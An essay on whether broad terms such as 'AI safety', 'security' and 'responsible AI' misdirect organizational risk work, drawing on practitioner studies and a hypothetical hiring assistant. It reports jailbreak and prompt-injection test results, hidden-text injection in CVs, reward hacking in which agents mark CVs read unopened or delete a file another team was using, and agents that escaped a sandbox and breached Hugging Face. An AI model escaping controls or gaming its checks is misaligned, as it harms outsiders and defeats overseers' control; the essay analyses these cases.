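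The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, so Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the two groups as fragile. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration seems to be a normal feature of co-authorship.

Safety researchers and ethics researchers both say they work on alignment, but according to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. A funder who offered grants for "alignment" without defining it could end up supporting either kind of work. A shared word could plausibly misdirect money this way, but showing that it happens would require grant records.

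One of their proposals is a shared benchmark in which a model must resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. This would avoid the problem with the average of 76, as long as a model had to pass both parts.

### Law, liability and attacks

The differences between security, privacy and fairness have good explanations unrelated to labels. For privacy, an obvious one is the law. In the AI Index, 60% of organizations say that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation influences their decisions about responsible AI, compared with 43% for the EU's AI Act and 33% for NIST's framework. Deng and colleagues also attribute privacy's high ranking to regulation.

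Liability also gives companies more reason to focus on security. In the company reports that the Partnership on AI studied, companies warned investors about data breaches far more often than about unfair treatment. Attacks also give companies an immediate reason to act, which managers can see without an umbrella term. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers built copies of its website to collect shoppers' payment details, a kind of fraud that AI has made much easier.

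Fairness may also be less relevant to many companies. If a company uses AI only to write code, there is no risk of the AI treating job applicants unequally. Only about 15% of the companies in the UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation study said they use AI in human resources.

Politics may help explain the recent decline in efforts to mitigate unfairness. Between McKinsey's two surveys, the White House ordered NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The terms "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" were about as broad before the order as after it, so their breadth alone can't explain the decline.

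None of these studies isolates the effect of wording, but an experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers could give several hundred managers the same description of the hiring assistant and the same budget. Half would see guidance under the single heading "trustworthy AI", and the other half would see guidance that lists security, fairness, privacy and alignment separately. The researchers could then compare how the two groups divide the money. Controlled experiments are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed.

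### Clearer terms as an investment

Even if confusing terms waste some effort, an organization has to decide whether fixing them is worth more than other work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible investments in AI security. The resulting agenda lists harmonized terminology among the foundations for collective action, but not among the ten most important priorities or the six most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, and a hub for security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

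These are the opinions of a small group, most of whom had no reason to consider whether "security" crowds out fairness. Some of the people who wrote the report work for a company that sells red teaming, and specifications for red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the affiliation and had independent reviewers check for bias.

The low ranking may also understate the value of clearer terms, because other priorities depend on them. Incident sharing, for example, ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, but it will be hard to do well while OpenAI accepts reports of data theft under safety and Microsoft files them under security.

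## Does shared vocabulary hide threat models?

An organization could divide its budget sensibly between security, fairness and other concerns and still misread test results. Suppose the hiring assistant's vendor calls the underlying model "safe" because it refused 99.5% of harmful requests in a test. That figure covers only the requests in the test, and a determined attacker would choose different ones. The employer will probably assume the assistant is protected against deliberate misuse when it may not be.

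### Five hundred tries

A failure rate of 0.5% is reassuring if the requests come from ordinary users who occasionally ask for something they shouldn't, since the model would answer only about five of every 1,000 such requests. But an attacker needs only one answer and can keep asking. If each try independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500). The chance passes 50% at the 139th try. If the model failed a tenth as often, 500 tries would still give the attacker about a 22% chance.

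Real tries aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose that, out of 200 harmful requests, the model always answers one and never answers the other 199. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who wants one of the 199 answers could ask 500 times and get nothing, while an attacker who wants the remaining one gets it on the first try. After a refusal, an attacker can also change the request and borrow ideas that worked for others, so the chance of success may rise with each try. If the developer suspends an account after ten refusals, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of success per account, but may have more accounts.

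Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a participant would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them, about one in four, ever succeeded. Most may have given up after a few messages, or some may be much better at this than others. The attempts also weren't all independent, because each message counts as an attempt and many build on earlier messages in the same conversation.

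### Why Qi and colleagues want both in one process

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They associate safety with harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security with harm that outsiders do to the system. Even a large sample of normal use provides little information about attacks, because an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to a fault can trigger it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million uses.

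Accident prevention usually minimizes the average loss over a fixed range of situations. Security minimizes the largest loss an opponent can cause, so one successful attack can discredit a defense that works almost all the time. Alignment training mostly minimizes the average loss. The developer collects harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, which lowers the failure rate for similar requests.

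Qi and colleagues want every risk process to cover both safety and security rather than separate the two. Security is often a precondition for safety, because an attacker who disables a guardrail brings back every harm that it prevented. They also want each process to name both explicitly. Otherwise researchers might campaign for rules on "AI safety" and assume that these cover attacks, while the officials who write the rules assume that they don't.

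Qi and colleagues' best evidence comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law on it. The old rules didn't lead manufacturers to consider attackers, though the growing use of networked devices might have called for new rules anyway. Qi and colleagues also searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. This is weaker evidence, since a developer can test for attacks and call the work "safety", as OpenAI does when it accepts reports of data theft under its safety bounty.

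A team that considers only attackers can make mistakes too. Some developers put hidden watermarks in AI-generated text so that people can recognize it. A determined forger can probably remove the watermark, so it fails as a security measure, but it still helps identify text from the many people who never try to remove it. Qi and colleagues warn that an organization focused on strong attackers may discard easy measures like this one.

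### How safeguards do under attack

In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts to break them, but that breaking those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. A cost estimate is more useful here than a failure rate because a threat model can include an attacker's budget.

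An attack designed for a particular system can also give a very different result from a standard set of attacks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside firm's test of the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because his attack was unlike those in the test. If the firm's 720 attempts are treated as independent, their failure suggests a success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like the ones it tried.

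These tests cover all of a product's defenses together, which may include filters and account monitoring, so they can't isolate the effect of alignment training. That training is easier to undo than the word "aligned" suggests. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) reviews research in which a small amount of further training broke a model's alignment, and even harmless training data weakened it. The hiring assistant's vendor trained the model further to fill vacancies fast, so the employer can't assume the original refusal rate still applies, even though nobody meant to weaken the model's alignment.

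### A system can do its job and still cause harm

The distinction between accidents and attacks leaves out systems that work exactly as specified and still cause harm. On these grounds, Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that alignment is neither the same as safety nor part of it. Khlaaf regards alignment with human values as a system requirement, which in engineering expresses what somebody wants the system to do. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm that results from meeting such a requirement.

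Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to speed up, slow down or swerve beyond a set limit. A car that reached the correct lane every time by cutting off other drivers would satisfy the first requirement but violate the second.

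The argument works well for fairness. An employer might sincerely want an unbroken work history and get an assistant that selects for it perfectly, yet selection rates could still be unequal. Someone who defines alignment as a match with society's values could call this assistant misaligned, as IBM writers Jonker and Gomstyn call a hiring tool that prefers men. Khlaaf responds that even a well-intentioned specification needs a separate risk assessment.

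Suppose the employer does specify equal selection rates for men and women, and for a majority and a minority ethnic group. With 100 applicants in each row, this result meets the specification:

| Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|
| Majority men | 20% |
| Majority women | 30% |
| Minority men | 30% |
| Minority women | 20% |

Men and women both get through at a rate of 25%, as do the two ethnic groups, so the ratio is 1.00 on each comparison. But minority women get through at only two-thirds the rate of minority men. The assistant has met a specification written to make it fair, and a risk assessment of who might still lose out could reveal the gap.

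Agents are a less clear test case. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the evaluation. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who rejected the description of the agent as rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If he is right, the incident illustrates Khlaaf's argument, because the system harmed an outsider while pursuing its assigned goal.

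But OpenAI calls the actions unintended, and the agents bypassed controls that their developer had deliberately put in place. By OpenAI's own definition of alignment, which includes responsiveness to human oversight, the agents were misaligned. Whether they met their specification depends on whether it included those limits or only the task. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's test that same month. The conditions were different, and resisting malicious users doesn't guarantee that a model won't break into something itself.

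Khlaaf is right that meeting a specification doesn't establish safety. The claim that alignment isn't part of safety depends more on definitions. Khlaaf's account of safety includes harm from failed attempts to carry out an intention, so anyone assessing an agent's safety would have to check whether it pursues the wrong goal.

### How red teaming became evidence of safety

Khlaaf also objects to borrowed security terms. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI, the term came to mean probing a language model for harmful output and later updating the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would often be more accurate. A customer who knows the older meaning might assume that someone had tested whether the vendor could detect an attack, when testers had only probed the model for harmful output.

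The term "responsible AI" can cause a similar misunderstanding. In TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety*, Stuart Battersby of the testing company Chatterbox Labs says businesses often think a model is good to use because it has responsible AI built in, although the term mostly refers to governance. He has a commercial interest in persuading them to test more. His definition of safety combines harmful content, bias and the strength of controls, so a business that adopted it would still need to ask which of these a "safety test" had covered.

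Spelda and Stritecky try to explain how alignment training and red teaming came to be seen as enough. They start with the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank alternative answers. A reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer trains the main model to earn high predicted scores. Red teamers look for remaining gaps, and the developer repeats the training on what they find.

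This cycle doesn't guarantee safety. People may give careless or biased rankings, and the reward model may generalize incorrectly from good ones. The reward model can also create a fairness problem, because the people whose preferences it learns may represent only some social groups. Testing can't catch every problem because, as with ordinary software, there are too many cases to try. A program with just 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion paths, so testers try a sample and make assumptions about the rest.

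Spelda and Stritecky say that companies admitted these limits, announced research programs to deal with them, and pointed to red teaming as action already under way. They compare this to the routines governments use to support claims about security in areas such as migration and terrorism. President Biden's October 2023 executive order then included red teaming as a way to find harmful capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the order accepted alignment and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety.

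That conclusion goes further than Spelda and Stritecky's evidence. A government can call for a test without believing that the test proves safety. They also suggest that red teaming's role may have come from a successful partnership between government and industry. They analyze documents and earlier research, and don't trace how officials made the decision. Their technical argument holds up regardless of how officials came to rely on red teaming. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

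Their proposal to use small models for narrow tasks would help the employer. They argue that developers can more easily align and test a model that does only a few things, and cite one that LinkedIn adapted to match candidates with jobs. Khlaaf similarly wants every assessment to specify the conditions a system is designed for, much as regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Someone assessing one hiring assistant for one kind of job could at least specify whose selection rates to compare and what an applicant might gain by cheating.

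### Treating every failure as an attack

The opposite error is to assume that somebody attacked the system. Suppose the vendor tells the hiring assistant to clear a backlog of unread CVs by Friday, and it marks 400 as read without opening them. A security team might search for a stolen password or hidden text in the files and find neither. The assistant took a shortcut that satisfied the measure of success, a failure known as reward hacking.

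Gray Swan's figures show that this happens without any attacker. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. For three newer models, Gray Swan's results can be set beside those from its attack tests:

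| Model | Breaks per attempt, chemical weapons | Breaks per attempt, biological weapons | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests. If that pattern held widely, perhaps because developers who work hard on one problem tend to work hard on the rest, a buyer who saw only one result would have some idea of the others. But three models from two companies are too few to establish the pattern, and the buyer couldn't learn how to stop the cheating from a result on attacks. Gray Swan itself files reward hacking under "loss of control" and has separate headings for security and bias.

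Other experiments confirm that agents cheat without an outsider's help. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models without prompting any of them to cheat, and all five tried to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums.

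Cheating can spread between agents like an infection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. That instruction more or less invited cheating, so the rate may be lower in other settings. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

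A security team that saw this pattern would understandably suspect malware, and some of its usual measures might help. Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Keeping cheats out of the shared record, as the team would quarantine an infected file, might therefore work better than labeling them. But quarantine wouldn't have stopped the 33% who cheated before they had anything to copy. To stop them, the vendor would need a check that was harder to fool or an instruction that didn't make passing the check the goal.

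### When separate teams miss the connection

Separate teams can also miss a threat, although the points above seem to favor strict separation. Suppose a recruitment agency hides text in its clients' CVs. The text raises their scores and makes the assistant include other applicants' salaries in its replies to the agency. Most of the clients belong to one group, so the selection rates shift too. The privacy officer sees a leak and restricts access to files. Human resources sees unequal rates and drops a selection criterion that didn't cause them. If neither tells the security team, the hidden text stays in the CVs and the agency keeps its advantage. Cisco raised the same kind of problem when it argued for testing attacks and harmful content together.

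Records of real agent failures give this reply some support. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories and could give one incident several labels, for instance if an agent was overeager and also destroyed data. The published counts average about 1.4 labels per incident. Nobody has verified the reports, and the categories all describe misbehavior by agents, so the counts don't show how often an attack, a leak and a biased result occur together.

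The Hugging Face breach is a better-documented combination. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent running on an unknown model. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face was right to treat the breach as an attack, because it had to close the same holes whether or not a person had intended the attack. OpenAI had to fix its containment and also find out why its models had behaved this way, so its report has one chapter of security lessons, such as making controls independent of each other, and another on alignment, which describes reward hacking as common in training and evaluations.

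There seems to be no documented incident in which a wrong label clearly delayed the response. The closest case is OpenAI taking ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but tracing the activity and deciding what to disclose could take that long even with perfectly clear terms. There were earlier signs in May, when OpenAI's agents used an internal software tool in unexpected ways to communicate, and in early July, when they compromised it and caused an outage. If staff filed the outage as an ordinary reliability problem, the label might have led them to miss a warning, but that is speculation. Companies could settle such questions by recording in incident reports what they first called a problem, what they finally called it and when they changed their minds.

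## Does shared vocabulary help organizations act?

Some confusion about words may be worth tolerating if it gets people to cooperate. Suppose the employer with the hiring assistant starts a monthly meeting on "responsible AI". The head of security comes to talk about hidden text in CVs, the privacy officer about the leaked salary and the head of human resources about selection rates. Only the head of security would have come to a meeting on prompt injection. Organization theory gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that the broader meeting will lead to any work.

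### Cooperation without agreement

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a natural history museum in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, while its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about how the environment limits where species live. They relied on amateur collectors who enjoyed camping trips, trappers who wanted money, and a university that had to serve the people of the state. These groups had different purposes but worked together, and Star and Griesemer conclude that consensus is "not necessary for cooperation".

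Part of their explanation is the boundary object, something that several groups share but each uses in its own way. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognize it. California was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones within the same outline. "Responsible AI" might work like that outline, with the security team filling in attacks and human resources filling in selection rates.

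Besides the outline, the museum had standard methods. Grinnell made collectors preserve animals in a set way and record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. Collectors didn't need to know any evolutionary theory for him to use what they sent. Star and Griesemer give these methods as much credit as the boundary objects. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that many researchers had kept only the idea of flexible meaning and neglected how people organize their work and information, and how they move between a loose common version of an object and their own detailed one. By that standard, a phrase isn't a boundary object just because every department understands it differently.

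In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that vague language, used as what he called strategic ambiguity, can help organizations. People in them often have conflicting goals, and ambiguity lets them unite behind a statement without giving up their differences. It also makes change easier. But Eisenberg added that ambiguity preserves privileged positions and amplifies what listeners already think of the speaker. Employees may therefore hear "responsible AI" as a promise or as public relations, depending on whether they trust their company.

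Other researchers have been less positive. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of work that treats ambiguity as a resource for collective action and another that treats it as an obstacle. The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Ambiguous Communication* summarizes a study in which employees understood an ambiguous message the way their managers told them to. If that is common, employees will tend to understand "responsible AI" the way the person in charge of it does.

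### What happened with nanotechnology

*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) shows that a broad term can attract a lot of funding. In the 1990s, many scientists who worked on very small structures were happy to call their field materials science or chemistry. In early 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It brought together US agencies that were not known for collaborating on science, and other countries joined a funding race. Research centers put "nanotechnology" in their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

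The single word then caused trouble in debates about risk and regulation, because it made very different technologies sound alike. The European Commission began writing "nanosciences and nanotechnologies" in the plural. Governments also began to ask what they were getting for their money. In the Netherlands, a national research program faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on work related to possible risks. The umbrella term had helped raise the money, but it took a separate, specific demand to direct some of it to risk.

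### A label without the work

A label can also benefit an organization that doesn't act on it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival in return. To protect that legitimacy, they may loosen internal coordination and control and let daily work diverge from the formal structure, which is known as decoupling. For example, the employer might set up a responsible AI committee but never ask it for the selection rates, to avoid having a ratio of 0.70 on record.

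Something similar has happened in employment law. Deng and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman on how human resources departments responded to US antidiscrimination law. Companies can respond to a vague legal duty by setting up procedures, and courts may accept those procedures as evidence of diligence even if the company's practices haven't changed. The hiring assistant falls under the same body of law, so its owner has the same temptation to add procedures without changing practices.

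Both theories predict that companies will create committees and policies, so counting these can't show which theory is right. Better evidence would be whether engineers, lawyers and recruiters do anything differently in their daily work, and whether companies ever change a product after a bad test result.

### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The review by Deng and colleagues of research published up to August 2025 is the broadest source on daily work. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until no new papers turned up. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies of people in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two were controlled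 experiments.

The review therefore offers strong evidence of what practitioners say they do, but weak evidence of why things change. Most of the studies also examine older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

Studies have found that responsible AI work has grown within companies, which now employ responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some check AI tools against risk thresholds before deploying them. In one study, fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employers supported learning about it. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in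 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners saw a shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Most of the other comparisons over time involve different people, so part of the apparent progress may be due to differences in who agreed to take part.

If practitioners describe their work accurately, this is more than decoupling. But more than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the necessary expertise and training. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Staff described having to fit fairness tests into product deadlines, and some feared the tests were becoming a formality. Startups had the most trouble getting support.

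Lack of training can undo the benefit of having a fairness policy. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which doesn't help much if a gap in someone's work history gives the same information. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair.

This could happen with the hiring assistant. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 40 in the first and 28 in the second are qualified. The assistant selects 30 and 21 of them, all qualified. It has selected 75% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it passes a test called equal opportunity. But the second group's selection rate is only 0.70 times the first's, which fails the usual test for disparate impact, so someone has to know which test addresses the question the employer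 needs to answer.

### From policy to engineering

Translation between professions is a recurring problem in the review. Engineers often aren't trained to explain a fairness audit to managers, designers or compliance staff. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Interview studies from 2021 to 2024 repeatedly found product managers and compliance professionals who felt unprepared to do this. A survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that companies had difficulty using large technology firms' published guidelines, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

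A common term may bring people in different roles into a discussion, but they seem to need a go-between or a document to make further progress. In several studies, program managers and user experience designers filled the go-between role. One research team worked with AI developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing a system's impact. The template's users praised it for fitting the EU's AI Act while being practical during development.

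Deng and colleagues want researchers to design more "boundary objects" of this kind, such as reports, narratives, templates and visualizations. These are much closer to Grinnell's standard notebook than to a phrase like "trustworthy AI". Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a tool made for a particular use, industry or stage of development.

### What developers hear in "AI safety"

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build software on AI models that somebody else has trained, and analyzed 16 of the interviews. They asked an open question about the developers' "considerations regarding AI safety" and let them interpret the term for themselves. One talked about answers that are offensive or break local laws. Another listed jailbreaks, stolen data, bugs in AI-written code, racist output and hallucinations. A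 third mentioned privacy and hallucinations.

The developers may have had broader concerns than these answers suggest. When someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back to technical failures. Gao and colleagues then surveyed 86 other practitioners, but asked them to rate specific failures and didn't define "AI safety", so the survey shows which failures worry them but not what they understand by the term.

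There is a good case that this translation was useful. A developer can test for leaked data or racist output, but not for "safety" in general. One interviewee's speech recognition product was meant for children in rural areas. The developer turned a general worry about unfair treatment into a practical task, working with local organizations to record more accents and using the recordings to improve the model.

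But people may also interpret a broad term as the job they already have. The developer who mentioned privacy and hallucinations explained that these were the main focus of their work. Several such developers could all say they work on AI safety while nobody compares selection rates. Biased or harmful content came up in 13 of the 16 interviews, but developers can notice such content by reading a model's output, and reading the output wouldn't reveal unequal selection rates.

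Misuse may be another gap. Only six interviewees mentioned irresponsible or unintended use, and it had the survey's lowest average importance rating, though still high at 4.21 out of 5. Gao and colleagues found such use in 31% of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, but news coverage skews which cases the database includes. The developers also tended to address risks late. Fourteen described testing for failures, but only five looked into a model's background and only three considered what might be sensitive for the software's users.

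Supplying definitions might help, though the evidence is thin. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) gave 34 practitioners definitions of four principles and asked which had come up in their projects. Twenty named privacy, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness. The researchers suspect that practitioners sometimes fail to recognize these issues. The study had no comparison group without definitions, so we can't tell whether the definitions made any difference.

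### Who takes charge

Organizations differ in which department leads on AI risk. Information security is the most common lead in McKinsey's survey, but at only 21% of organizations. Privacy officers are not among the three most common answers, though some may work in risk and compliance.

Deng and colleagues report that more companies now have steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments. Some researchers have also proposed algorithm review boards, modeled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. These review boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. A board without authority can discuss the hiring assistant every month but can't make the vendor stop rewarding it for speed.

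Two developers in the study by Gao and colleagues show the difference it makes when someone is responsible for a decision. One, who handles customers' data, asks the legal or compliance team and reports that "if they say no, I just stop". Another complained of having no specialist in AI safety at all. The first developer's company may well have an equally vague policy, but its legal or compliance team can stop the work.

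None of these studies compares fairness work under security leaders with fairness work under anyone else. Security leaders could help, since their departments are used to keeping inventories, handling incidents and shutting systems down. But Deng and colleagues report that restrictions on collecting demographic data already make some responsible AI work difficult, and a security chief or privacy officer who sensibly collects as little personal data as possible could leave nobody able to compute selection rates.

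McKinsey could probably help answer this, because it asked organizations both who leads and which risks they mitigate. If the same 500 or so organizations answered both questions, security leads at about 105 of them. That is enough to detect a large difference in fairness work between those organizations and the others, but not a small one.

Even when someone at the employer is clearly responsible for the hiring assistant, their control over it is limited. The employer holds the applicants' data, but the vendor controls the reward, and the developer of the underlying model knows how it was trained. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies define who is responsible for outcomes, assign dedicated staff to that work and set out how to escalate concerns. The studies did not test this advice, and for the hiring assistant, the employer would also have to write it into the contract with the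 vendor.

### When a broad label leads to work

When people did act, they usually had something more specific than the label. Data protection law supported work on privacy. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Even the prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies and assign staff, although Meyer and Rowan would expect some of those policies to be for show.

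The employer's monthly meeting is therefore reasonably likely to achieve something if the head of human resources leaves with the job of computing selection rates, the data and time to do it, and a threshold at which the assistant must be paused. The rates also need to go on a form that the head of security can read, so that a sudden shift prompts a check for hidden text. The members can disagree about what "responsible" means as long as they agree on what goes on the form and who can pause the assistant.

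After a year, the employer could check the minutes for a release the group delayed or a setting it changed. If it finds neither, the assistant may be unusually good, but more likely the meetings have stopped affecting the work.
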